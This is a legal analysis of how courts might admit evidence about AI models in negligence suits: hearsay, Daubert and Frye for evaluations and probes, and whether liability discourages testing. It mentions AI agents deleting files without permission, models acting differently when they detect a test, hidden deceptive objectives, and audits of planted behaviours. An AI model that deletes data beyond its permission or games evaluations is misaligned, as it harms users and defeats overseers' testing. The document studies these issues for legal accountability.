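Once the family have a record, they need the judge to admit it. The most common objection will be that the record is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered for its truth. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement.

Suppose an outside tester wrote to the clinic's developer in March that the agent deleted files without permission. The message is hearsay if the family offer it to prove that the agent did so, but not if they offer it to prove that the developer had been warned, because even a mistaken warning gives a company reason to investigate. The developer can dispute the tester's conclusion, but that does not keep the message from the jury. The family would have to show that someone at the company received the message, and the judge could tell jurors to consider it only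 as evidence of a warning.

Evidence restricted in this way can still help a negligence plaintiff, because jurors judge the developer on the information it had. A message that they may consider only as a warning is still relevant to whether releasing the agent in April was careless. Similarly, the family could offer a published paper to show what information was available to a developer that looked for it.

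They would need to prove the danger itself if the developer denied that its agent behaved this way. They would also need to prove it to establish causation, because a mistaken warning might not have led to any precaution that would have saved the patient. The table shows how four kinds of record could be admitted for either purpose in federal court.

| Record | To prove that the developer was warned | To prove that the model was dangerous |
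|---|---|---|
| System card | Admissible, because the developer wrote it | The developer's own statement |
| Internal message | Admissible if it reached someone whose knowledge counts as the company's | The developer's own statement, if the message concerned the sender's job |
| Independent tester's report | Admissible if the developer had received it in time to act | The tester's business record, or the developer's statement if it adopted the findings |
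| Government institute's report | Admissible if the developer had received it or should have known of it in time | A public agency's findings |

A system card is the easiest of a developer's records to admit. Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it, even if the statement admits no fault. A developer cannot use this rule to offer its own system card as proof that its model was safe. It would need a hearsay exception, or engineers willing to testify and face cross-examination.

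Whether internal messages are admissible depends more on the court. The federal rule covers an employee's statement about a matter within the scope of the job, so an engineer's complaint that the agent keeps deleting files could be used to prove that it does. California generally requires that the company authorised the employee to speak on its behalf, and its courts tend to find such authority only for senior people. Dozens of suits against OpenAI are now before a California state judge. Those plaintiffs could use a junior tester's message about a danger to show that the company was warned, but they might need the tester's live testimony to prove that the danger existed.

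A developer's records might also be admitted under the business records exception, which covers a record that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the event, as a regular practice of the business. A bug tracker entry from routine red-teaming fits well, but an angry late-night message probably does not. Records that a company prepares for a lawsuit are suspect. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court would not let a railroad use its engineer's statement about an accident as a business record, because running trains did not require such statements.

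The same exception can cover an independent tester's report if the tester produces such reports routinely and someone from the organisation can explain how it produces them. Hiring the tester does not make the report the developer's own statement. In *Kirk v. Raymark Industries* (1995), a federal appeals court held that an expert's earlier testimony was not the statement of the company that hired the expert, because a company does not control an independent expert. METR and Redwood Research, which analysed the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request, would probably count as independent. A plaintiff would do better to find a document in which OpenAI accepted their findings, or to call one of the researchers as a witness.

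Rule 803(8) admits factual findings in a government report if they come from a legally authorised investigation, unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court held that these findings can include conclusions and opinions based on the investigation. The UK AI Security Institute's report on GPT-6.2 Astra should have a reasonable chance of being admitted, since the rule is not limited to American agencies. OpenAI could argue that testing models with the developer's cooperation is not the kind of investigation the rule covers. It could also point to the setup error that gave the model a head start, though the institute's openness about the error makes the report look more trustworthy.

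A record can contain more than one layer of hearsay. If a red-team report quotes a customer who says that the agent deleted a folder, the family need a hearsay exception or exclusion for the report and for the customer's words, unless they offer both only to show that the developer had been warned.

An AI agent is not the developer's agent in the legal sense, so its written reasoning is not the company's statement. But that reasoning may not be hearsay either, because the hearsay rule applies to what people say. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker generated by Google Earth was not hearsay, and a judge could treat an agent's transcript the same way. The output's accuracy would still be a concern. *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (Grimm, Grossman and Cormack, 2021) stresses whether a system measures or predicts what it should and whether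 it does so consistently. If the family offer the clinic's log only to show which commands the agent ran, they need to prove that the log is genuine, but not that the agent's explanations were true.

### Unfair prejudice

Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if risks such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value as proof. Prejudice is unfair when it tempts jurors to decide on an improper basis, so evidence is not unfairly prejudicial merely because it shows that the developer was careless.

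In the clinic's case, the developer could reasonably object to a test showing that the same model gives useful advice on biological weapons, because the result would frighten jurors and have almost no bearing on the deleted files. The same objection applies to an executive's remark that AI might end the world. The admissibility of a chart of a feature labelled "deception" is more debatable. If the family want the chart only to show that managers received a warning, the judge could admit the memo that contained it and explain to jurors that the label is a researcher's interpretation.

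The word "substantially" favours admission, and judges often compromise. They can remove a few lines, limit the number of transcripts or tell jurors what they may use a document to prove. The developer may want more transcripts admitted. If the family show the jury ten failures from a red-team report, the developer can ask to show how many attempts the testers made.

### Later fixes and investigations

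If, a week after the patient's death, the developer changes its agent to ask for confirmation, Rule 407 bars the family from using the change to prove negligence or a product defect. The rule is mainly meant to avoid discouraging companies from making repairs. A change also does not prove earlier carelessness, since a careful company may improve its product after any accident.

Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury. If the developer had added the confirmation step for its other customers between the April release and the patient's death, the rule would not stop the family from telling the jury. The rule also allows evidence of a later change for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the developer disputes it. If the developer's witness testifies that no confirmation step could have worked, the court may admit evidence that the developer now uses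 one.

California's rule is more favorable to some plaintiffs. Its Evidence Code also bars the use of later repairs to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar does not apply to strict product liability. In a suit with both kinds of claim, jurors might hear about the confirmation step but have to ignore it when deciding negligence.

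An evaluation that the developer runs after an accident is usually not a remedial measure under Rule 407. The Tenth Circuit held in *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986) that the rule did not cover tests a manufacturer had run after a crash, and the First Circuit reached a similar conclusion about a manufacturer's reports in *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992). The Fifth Circuit explained in *Brazos River Authority v. GE Ionics* (2006) that only the changes resulting from an investigation, not the investigation itself, make an accident less likely.

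The Ninth Circuit, which covers California's federal courts, has been less consistent. In *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), it treated a police department's internal investigation and disciplinary proceedings as remedial measures. Three years later, in a case about an air crash in Bali, it distinguished remedial measures from the first steps in deciding whether any are needed. An AI evaluation is much closer to those first steps than to disciplining an employee.

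On this view, if the clinic's developer tested the agent after the death and found three unauthorised deletions in 3,000 tasks, Rule 407 would not exclude the result. But a decision to run that test before every future release would be a remedial measure, because it changes how the company works. The judge could therefore admit the test report but remove the page announcing the new policy.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack mixes the two. Its timeline of the earlier warnings is investigation, and so is its statement that some signals "should have" led to an earlier response. OpenAI could still object under Rule 403 that jurors would mistake hindsight for an admission.

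OpenAI's test of an automated review system is harder to classify. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI ran the system on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the models' dangerous actions. If the system already existed in July, OpenAI was testing a precaution it could have used. If OpenAI built it afterwards, adopting it was a remedial measure, and a judge might exclude the test as well because it describes how the new measure performs. A plaintiff could then ask to use the test to prove that monitoring was feasible, if OpenAI disputed that, or have an expert run a tool that was available before July on the same records.

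## Expert testimony under Rule 702 and Daubert

A judge may admit a test report but exclude the testimony of the plaintiff's expert who would explain it. Few jurors could work out without an expert what three unauthorised deletions in 3,000 simulated tasks imply about the risk to a clinic's server. If the judge excludes the expert, the plaintiff often loses before trial because the remaining evidence does not meet the burden of production.

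An engineer who watched the clinic's agent delete a folder in March can describe what happened without qualifying as an expert. Under Rule 701, however, a lay witness cannot give an opinion based on specialised knowledge, so the engineer would have to qualify as an expert before telling jurors how often the agent would delete files in ordinary use. The rules on experts also do not apply to a warning that the family offer only to show notice.

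### Rule 702 and three Supreme Court decisions

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in federal court, even when state law governs the negligence claim. Since December 2023, the side offering an expert has had to show the judge that each of the following is more likely than not:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury.
- The testimony rests on enough facts or data.
- The expert used reliable principles and methods.
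- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

These requirements were mostly in the rule already. The 2023 amendment added the standard of proof because many courts had been treating the requirements as matters for the jury to weigh, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The judge now has to decide first whether they are met. The judge does not decide whether the expert is right, so experts who disagree can both testify.

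The best-known guide to reliability is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two boys with birth defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea during pregnancy. The Supreme Court held that scientific evidence no longer had to be generally accepted to be admitted in federal court. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025) lists five factors judges should consider instead: testing, peer review and publication, the error rate, standards for using the method, and acceptance among relevant scientists. A method does not have to satisfy all five.

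*Daubert* also requires the testimony to fit the dispute, however reliable it is. The Court's example was a study of the phases of the moon, which could help jurors decide whether a certain night was dark but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. Joiner was an adult with much less exposure and a different kind of cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts, writing that a court may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. It also told appeals courts to defer to trial judges on such rulings. An appeals court could therefore uphold both a judge who admitted expert testimony based on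 an AI evaluation and another who excluded testimony based on the same evaluation.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this screening to experts who rely on technical skill or experience instead of science. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger. The plaintiffs' expert examined the tyre by sight and touch and concluded that it was defective, because he did not find enough signs of misuse, although it was badly worn and had two poorly repaired punctures. The Court accepted that inspecting tyres can be a sound method, but upheld the exclusion of his testimony because he had not shown that his version of the method could identify the cause of this failure.

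### State courts and the *Frye* test

Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires a scientific method to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field to which it belongs". James Frye, who was on trial for murder, wanted an expert to testify that changes in his blood pressure showed he was telling the truth. The court excluded the testimony because this early form of lie detection had not gained that acceptance. Testimony based on a probe that supposedly detects deception in a language model would face much the same objection.

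Baker and Hobart expect *Frye* to be difficult to apply to AI because a judge has to identify the relevant field and decide what counts as acceptance in it. Most interpretability researchers accept probes as a useful tool, but many people in machine learning as a whole have never used one. Even researchers who accept probes for finding patterns may reject them as proof that a model lied.

The California judge hearing the coordinated suits against OpenAI will apply state law rather than Rule 702. California uses a version of *Frye* for new scientific techniques that jurors might think infallible, and it requires proof that the expert followed correct procedures in the case. *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) also requires judges to exclude speculative opinions from any expert. The judge would probably apply only *Sargon* to an ordinary evaluation that counts how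 often a chatbot gave dangerous answers, but might apply both tests to an interpretability probe.

### Four kinds of expert evidence

Here is how the *Daubert* factors apply to four kinds of evidence an expert might offer about the clinic's agent or the model in the hospital case, where a criminal disabled a network.

| Factor | Repeated capability evaluation | Expert red-teamer's findings | Probe or feature reading | Intervention on model internals |
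|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Others can rerun it on the same model | Others can repeat a successful input, but not the search that found it | Researchers can test it on sorted examples | Researchers can compare it with random changes |
| Error rate | Calculable for chance variation between runs | Unknown for flaws the tester missed | Known for the sorted examples, usually unknown elsewhere | Seldom reported |
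| Peer review | Some published tests, many private ones | Uncommon | Extensive, and often critical | Extensive, with mixed results |
| Controlling standards | Mostly each tester's own | Few | None for naming a feature | None for how strongly to change the model |
| General acceptance | Wide, as a measure of what a model can do | Wide, as a way to find flaws | As a research tool, not as a lie detector | As evidence of a cause, not of what a feature means |

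The repeated capability evaluation comes closest to satisfying Rule 702 and Daubert. The strongest argument for admitting it is that the developer can run the same tasks on the same model to check the expert's result. The developer's best reply is that the evaluation doesn't fit the case, because the criminal used the public version with its safeguards on. A judge could answer that objection by limiting the expert to an opinion about what the model can do.

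Rule 702 allows a red-teamer to qualify as an expert by experience, and the red-teamer could type the six messages into a preserved copy of the model and show the judge the resulting attack code. If the red-teamer also claimed that any competent criminal would have found the same weakness, then after *Kumho* they would have to support that opinion with something like a log of failed attempts or a test in which less experienced people tried to get the same result.

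The best argument for an intervention is that it is a controlled experiment when random changes are used for comparison. The developer would argue that altering a model's activations can push it into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and that researchers have not agreed on how to decide how strong the change should be. I expect a careful judge would admit a narrow opinion that the feature affected the deletions, but exclude an opinion about why the agent "wanted" to make them.

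A probe or feature reading is least likely to pass Rule 702 if the expert offers it as proof of deception. Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy on labelled examples, which counts in its favour. But accuracy on simple factual answers is weak evidence of accuracy on an agent's reports, and this is the same analytical gap as in *Joiner*. The expert would do better to check the probe against several hundred of this agent's reports and the matching server logs, and then claim only that it separates false reports from true ones.

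### From a test to this model and this accident

In lawsuits over toxic chemicals, the plaintiff usually has to prove both general causation, meaning that the chemical can cause the disease, and specific causation, meaning that it caused this person's disease. Similarly, an evaluation can show that a model is capable of deleting records without showing why it deleted the records at the clinic.

Experts who lack good human studies may rely on animal studies, and judges ask how closely the animals and doses resemble the plaintiff's situation. Testing another company's agent is similar to testing another species, and the number of attempts is roughly equivalent to the dose. If a red-teamer needed 5,000 attempts to make the agent delete something, the result is weak evidence of what it would do for a clinic that gave it one instruction.

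The AI expert has a large advantage if the original model is still available. The expert can give an exact copy of the agent the clinic's instruction a thousand times, whereas nobody can test a chemical on a copy of the plaintiff. But biologists know something about why mice and people respond differently to a chemical. AI researchers have much less theory for predicting whether a new system prompt (the developer's or customer's standing instructions to the model) will matter, so they usually have to test the change.

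Courts in toxic chemical cases sometimes require evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk. On remand in *Daubert* in 1995, the Ninth Circuit excluded the plaintiffs' experts partly because they could not show this for Bendectin. The threshold is a doubling because, if exposure multiplies a risk by *R*, roughly (*R* − 1) / *R* of the cases among exposed people would not have happened without it, and that share exceeds 50% only when *R* is above 2.

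The same calculation can help a negligence plaintiff prove that a missing precaution caused an injury. In the experiment imagined earlier, a confirmation step cut deletions from ten to two in 10,000 tasks, so *R* is 5 and the missing step accounts for about 80% of the deletions. With so few deletions, though, the 95% confidence interval for *R* runs from about 1.1 to 23, and at the lower end the missing step accounts for only 9%. If the expert ran 100,000 tasks without the step and 100,000 with it, and found 100 deletions and 20 respectively, the interval would run from about 3.1 to 8.1, and the missing step would account for between 68% and 88% of the deletions. The larger experiment is much harder for the developer to attack, and it requires mostly computing time.

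The result still has to fit the clinic's circumstances. If the confirmation step prevents nearly all deletions of temporary files but few deletions of medical records, the 80% average is misleading. The expert should run the comparison on requests like the clinic's.

Crash tests are a more favorable comparison for AI evaluations, because both test the product itself. But regulators publish detailed procedures for crash tests, while AI testers mostly write their own. Engineers can also use physics to estimate the result of a crash at 32 miles an hour from crashes at 30 and 35. An AI expert cannot interpolate like that between two wordings of a request, because a small change in wording can change the outcome completely.

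A car's structure also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, whereas some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that likewise detected laboratory emissions tests and could reduce pollution during them. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. An AI expert could similarly compare a model's test results with logs of its ordinary use.

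### What an error rate would mean

An error rate is the share of cases in which a method gives the wrong answer, so calculating one requires knowing the right answers. In a capability evaluation, a success is easier to verify than a failure. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it can break into that network, and the result is misleading mainly if the model cheated or had seen the solution during training. If the model fails, a better tester might have gotten it to succeed, and nobody knows how often that happens. A plaintiff who relies on a success is therefore in a stronger position under Daubert's error-rate factor than a developer who relies on a failure.

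Propensity is harder to measure before release, but developers can sometimes check it afterwards. Suppose the clinic's developer had used its tests to forecast how often earlier agents would misbehave in 20 ways, and its logs later showed that 16 forecasts were within a factor of three of the real rate. An expert could then testify that the method missed by more than a factor of three in 20% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. This error rate is crude, but it comes from comparing forecasts with observed behavior. A developer can calculate it more easily than a plaintiff because the developer has the logs.

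Logs would not settle whether a model has a hidden objective. A model that never deceives anyone in a million conversations might have no tendency to deceive, or it might not yet have been in a situation that triggers deception.

DNA-analysis software is an example of a method whose error rate can be measured well. Laboratories can mix DNA from known people and check whether a program identifies the right ones. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court held that a judge should have admitted results from one such program, STRmix. The court cited a study of about 300,000 people known not to have contributed to a mixture, in which STRmix wrongly favored including them about 1% of the time.

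Even that figure applies only to certain samples. In 2016, President Obama's science advisers thought studies had shown that such programs were reliable for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Gissantaner's estimated share was 7%. The appeals court accepted the evidence anyway, but the dispute shows why an expert should say which conditions an error rate covers.

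Planted-behaviour experiments such as *AuditBench* are the closest AI equivalent of laboratory-made DNA mixtures, since researchers know the right answer in both cases. But a laboratory mixture contains the same substance as one from a crime scene, while a model may store a planted behaviour differently from one that developed during ordinary training.

Suppose an audit finds 45 of 50 planted behaviours. Its 10% miss rate is reliable for behaviours planted in that way, but the audit might miss half of those that arise naturally, and the experiment could not show this. This weakens both a plaintiff's claim that the developer would have found the problem and a developer's claim that a clean audit shows there was no problem.

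Researchers could better estimate how often auditors find faults by using preserved older models whose faults users discovered after release. They would give these models to auditors who do not know about the faults and count how many the auditors find. The estimate would probably be too high, because faults that users have noticed are likely to be easier to find than the rest.

### When another AI model does the grading

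Testers often use a second AI model to grade the transcripts, since people cannot read hundreds of thousands of them. Furman writes that Rule 702 applies to AI that a testifying expert uses to reach a conclusion. An expert who relies on these grades would therefore have to defend the grading model as well as the test.

The clinic's family may not need a grader, because a server log shows which files disappeared. A grader is more useful when the outcome depends on meaning, such as whether a chatbot encouraged self-harm. Suppose it did so in 30 of 3,000 test conversations. If the grader catches 27 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 2,970, or about 59, it would report 86 harmful conversations, nearly three times the true number.

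The expert can remove the false alarms by having people read all 86 flagged conversations. Missed conversations are harder to find. If people read a random 300 of the 2,914 unflagged conversations and found nothing harmful, the expert could say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the unflagged conversations, or roughly 29, were harmful. If the readers also confirmed 27 of the flagged conversations as harmful, the expert could testify that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in between 27 and about 56 conversations, which is more defensible than the grader's count of 86.

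The human readers may disagree too, so the expert should have two people grade the same sample separately and report how often they agreed. The expert should also keep the transcripts and the grader's instructions and version number. If the provider later withdraws the grading model, people can still read the transcripts, but nobody can check why the model scored them as it did.

A developer's use of its own model as the grader is also open to objection, because the grader may miss the same warning signs as the tested model if both learned from similar data. A plaintiff's expert could check for this by having human graders and a different company's model regrade a sample.

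### What the Reference Manual tells judges

The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which the National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center publish for judges, includes a guide to AI by Baker and Hobart. They advise judges to apply the *Daubert* factors to a particular AI application and use, not to AI in general. They doubt that one leading case will settle the matter, as cases eventually did for ordinary DNA analysis, because each application has its own data, design and purpose.

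They tell judges to identify whether the data, the algorithm, the training method or the whole system is being tested. A judge then needs a baseline to compare the results with. Doctors can often establish whether a tumour was there, which gives a diagnostic program a baseline, but there is no clear baseline for a program that predicts reoffending, partly because prison itself may change what a person does later. By that standard, a test of whether an AI agent deletes files resembles the tumour diagnosis, while a claim about the agent's hidden motives is closer to the prediction of reoffending.

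The guide illustrates peer review with a Stanford program that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The program appeared to do better than doctors, but outside researchers found that it was also using the type of machine that had taken the X-ray. Portable machines are common in hospitals, where patients are sicker. An opposing expert should look for similar shortcuts in a probe.

Baker and Hobart find it hard to imagine credible peer review without access to the algorithm, its weights and its data. That requirement is too strict for a capability evaluation, because an outside team can check the finding without the weights by giving the same model the same tasks and comparing the results. It makes more sense for a probe or an intervention, which nobody can repeat without access to the model's internals.

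They also tell judges to ask whether an error rate was measured in an idealised laboratory or on the people the system will affect. They describe operating standards as voluntary, and even California's newer law on safety frameworks does not specify how many tasks a reliable evaluation needs. If a party claims trade secrecy and will not disclose material information about its AI evidence, even under a protective order, they think it should not be able to use that evidence.

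Most of this advice concerns AI output that a party offers as proof of something else, such as a face match or a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. In a negligence case against a developer, the expert has studied the model itself. The judge can often treat the evaluation as an ordinary experiment and ask how the testers chose the tasks, how many they ran and whether someone else can repeat the result.

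### Rulings so far

When Baker and Hobart wrote the guide, they knew of no court that had applied the *Daubert* factors to AI. No published ruling since 2025 appears to have decided when Rule 702 or a state equivalent allows an expert to testify about how a generative model behaves.

Two decisions from 2025 come fairly close to addressing how courts would treat AI evaluations under Rule 702. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case, a federal judge in California relied on expert tests in which Meta's Llama models would not reproduce more than 50 words of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. This suggests judges will take such experiments seriously, although the judge used the tests to decide a copyright question and did not explain what makes them reliable. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert's declaration on deepfakes because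 it cited articles that an AI model had invented. The fault was in how the expert prepared the declaration.

Judges in the first negligence cases involving AI evaluations will have to draw analogies to other fields. A judge who compares an evaluation to a crash test will probably be more willing to admit it than one who compares it to a study of mice.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by offering a program's output without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require that party to meet the same reliability requirements as for an expert. The original draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness gave it.

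The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026 (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The committee received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

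Critics disagreed about whether the proposed rule addressed an existing problem. A witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026 that a search of the case law had found no attempt to offer a generative model's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering other AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) objects that the rule would require judges to become experts on whether training data are reliable.

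The term "machine-generated" was also a difficulty because it could cover a great deal of ordinary computer output. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. The committee's revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

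The note to that draft sensibly advises judges that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, they should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. But a party could overcome this by having an expert explain the training and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the system has a low error rate.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment and to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met again on October 15 and began with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing"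 the AI rules project.

Even if the rule took effect, it would probably not cover most evaluation results. People conduct evaluations, and a person will nearly always testify about the results, so Rule 702 already applies. The agent's transcripts are machine-generated, but a list of the commands it ran is not equivalent to an expert opinion. Proskauer thinks the rule would extend to all litigation involving algorithmic outputs. Bloomberg Law describes it more narrowly, as covering AI output that amounts to an expert opinion, which is closer to the draft's text.

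The rule could apply to a few items in a developer's files. It would cover an AI auditor's report that the agent is unsafe if the family offered the report, without an expert, to prove that the agent is unsafe. It might also cover an AI grader's scores or a probe's output on the day of the accident. The agent's own explanation of why it deleted the records could also be covered if a party offered it as a reliable account of the cause, and it would be hard to validate.

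### The shortage of independent experts

To offer testimony under these rules, the plaintiff must first find an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that independent experts on the most capable models are few and often have ties to the companies that build those models. A tie can be a salary, a research grant, shares from an earlier job or model access that the developer could withdraw. Some of the best-qualified people may also have signed confidentiality agreements.

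These ties rarely disqualify a witness. Opposing counsel can ask about them in cross-examination, and jurors decide how much they matter. The greater problem for plaintiffs is that qualified researchers may refuse to testify in a case lasting a few months if they hope to work with the company for years. The developer can call its own engineers, who know the model better than anyone outside the company.

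Plaintiffs can reduce the problem by choosing evidence that does not require rare expertise. A competent software engineer or statistician could count the deletions in repeated runs, but few people could defend a circuit diagram. The family may still need a second expert who knows how developers decide whether to release a model.

Work published before the lawsuit can also help. When the Ninth Circuit reconsidered *Daubert*, it gave weight to whether experts had based their opinions on research done independently of the litigation. An evaluator who tested the agent in March and published the method would be in a better position than one the family's lawyers hired in December. However, evaluators who tested the model before release often depended on the developer for access.

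Under Rule 706, a federal judge can appoint a neutral expert and make the parties share the cost. In 1996, the judge overseeing the federal suits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists, who reported two years later that the evidence did not show that implants caused the diseases at issue. A judge could similarly appoint an expert to test the preserved agent under conditions that both sides had seen in advance. That would help a family who could not hire their own expert, although the judge would be choosing from the same small group of specialists.

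## Whether liability discourages testing

Suppose that, a month before release, the developer of the clinic's agent is deciding whether to test it on 3,000 office tasks. If the test finds unauthorised deletions, the results could help the dead patient's family prove notice, causation and perhaps the knowledge needed for punitive damages. If nobody runs the test, the family will have to argue about what it would have found. A company that thought only about lawsuits might skip the test, or run it and record very little.

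Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but considers it a serious flaw that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to look for dangers, on top of the reason bad publicity already gives them. He doubts that any change to the liability rules would fix this. The problem worries him more for AI than for other products because so much of the expertise needed to study the newest models is inside the companies that build them.

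Rane calls a similar problem the "foreseeability paradox". Ordinary people cannot predict what an AI model will do, and the developers who could find out have the least incentive to look. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini report a good deal of testing in their system cards, so she goes too far when she writes that they publish none. But a developer can publish many results and still avoid the tests most likely to embarrass it.

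### The argument from toxic chemicals

Two law professors made much the same argument about toxic products in 1997. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, one of them, Margaret Berger, explained why a company might rationally decide that testing and disclosure were "not in the corporation's best interest". She proposed that victims should not have to prove that a product can cause their disease if the company failed to study its risks.

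Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, described an "immunity for ignorance". Courts require someone who blames a chemical for a cancer to produce research linking the two. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research, and if it doesn't, probably nobody else will, so the victim has no case. She also described a "penalty for knowledge", because a manufacturer that does the research may supply the plaintiff's missing proof and cannot count on courts to reward its diligence.

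Wagner's argument is mainly about harms that appear long after exposure, because the cause of an immediate injury is usually easier to prove. The clinic's server log shows what the agent did, and an expert may be able to run the missing test on a saved copy, so this developer would gain less from not testing than a chemical company does. Her argument fits AI better when a chatbot gradually worsens its users' mental health, or when a criminal runs a downloaded model and the developer has no logs of its use.

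Companies may also respond by keeping quiet about dangers they already know about. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *AI's existential legal crisis* that the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence of foreseeability, and they expect the companies' chief lawyers to press for less candour. The column gives no example of a lawyer doing so. I think this would be poor advice for public warnings, since general remarks about disaster are weak evidence of breach anyway. Less candour in internal memos about a particular danger would protect the company more, but safety staff need to be able to write those memos frankly.

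### Reasons to test anyway

A developer with no test results has little to say in its defence. Ramakrishnan found no developer that had answered a suit over its model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers in these suits all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. He adds that under a negligence rule, a company's lawyer can tell managers that good testing offers some protection against ruinous liability.

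Ignorance is also a weak defence, because a company can be negligent if it should have known about a risk. Punitive damages can both discourage and encourage testing. They make a bad test result a serious legal risk for a company that ignores it, but a much smaller one for a company that fixes the problem. Jurors may also punish a company for hiding what it found.

Insurers can require tests before they sell coverage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, insures AI agents that pass its audits. Insurance gives developers less reason to test for disasters too large for anyone to insure. New state laws on safety frameworks and incident reports also make it harder for large developers to keep no records at all. Developers have a commercial reason to test as well, since customers will stop using an agent that loses their files.

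These pressures are strongest for tests that are already customary. A developer would look careless if it skipped a test that all its rivals ran. If nobody expects a test, skipping it carries little legal risk, while running it might produce a damaging document. Liability therefore probably discourages new kinds of test more than familiar ones, which is unfortunate because the dangers of AI keep changing.

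### Evidence from other industries

There is little direct evidence that liability has changed how much companies test. Wagner examined 43 chemicals subject to federal disclosure rules. She chose them partly because little was known about their toxicity. For each one, she counted patent mentions, safety studies and reported court cases involving claims of harm.

Commercial interest in a chemical did not predict long-term animal testing. The correlation between patents and these tests was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between court cases and epidemiological studies (studies of disease in groups of people) was 0.94. Wagner took this as strong evidence that research prompts lawsuits.

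The second figure is limited evidence because lawsuits can also prompt research, as they did with the nausea drug Bendectin, and people may both study and sue over a chemical because it is harmful. With only 43 chemicals, a few notorious ones could account for much of the correlation. Wagner also found no apparent relationship between court cases and long-term laboratory studies, which manufacturers could run before anyone was exposed. She did not compare companies facing different liability rules, so her data cannot show that liability caused the lack of testing.

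Some of the missing research may have existed in company files, although Wagner thought widespread secret testing unlikely. In the 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that handed over studies they should already have reported, and it received thousands.

Regulation seems to have had a clearer effect than liability, at least where it makes testing a condition of sale. Drug companies test extensively because they cannot sell a drug without doing so. The EPA could require tests of new industrial chemicals but had done so for only 4% of them by 1983, according to a source that Wagner cites.

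The evidence on product design is mixed, and neither of the two findings here measures testing. Wagner also cites a 1988 survey of 250 companies, in which 19% had made products safer in anticipation of liability and 13% had redesigned them. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst concluded in 1990 that product liability did not greatly influence car design, because its messages were "weak and full of static".

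Cybersecurity offers better evidence that lawyers change what companies write down. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that after a cyberattack, lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client, and limited who inside the company could see the findings. The interviews cannot show how common this is, and they concern investigations after an attack, not tests before a release. But an AI developer's lawyers would have much the same reasons to restrict a red-team report.

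### Whether strict liability would remove the problem

Ramakrishnan argues that even under strict liability, where a company pays for harm regardless of fault, evidence of what it knew would expose it to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. The victim would also still have to prove causation, which would give the company a reason to avoid creating evidence that its product causes harm. He thinks strict liability would strengthen that reason, because careful conduct would no longer reduce what the company owes.

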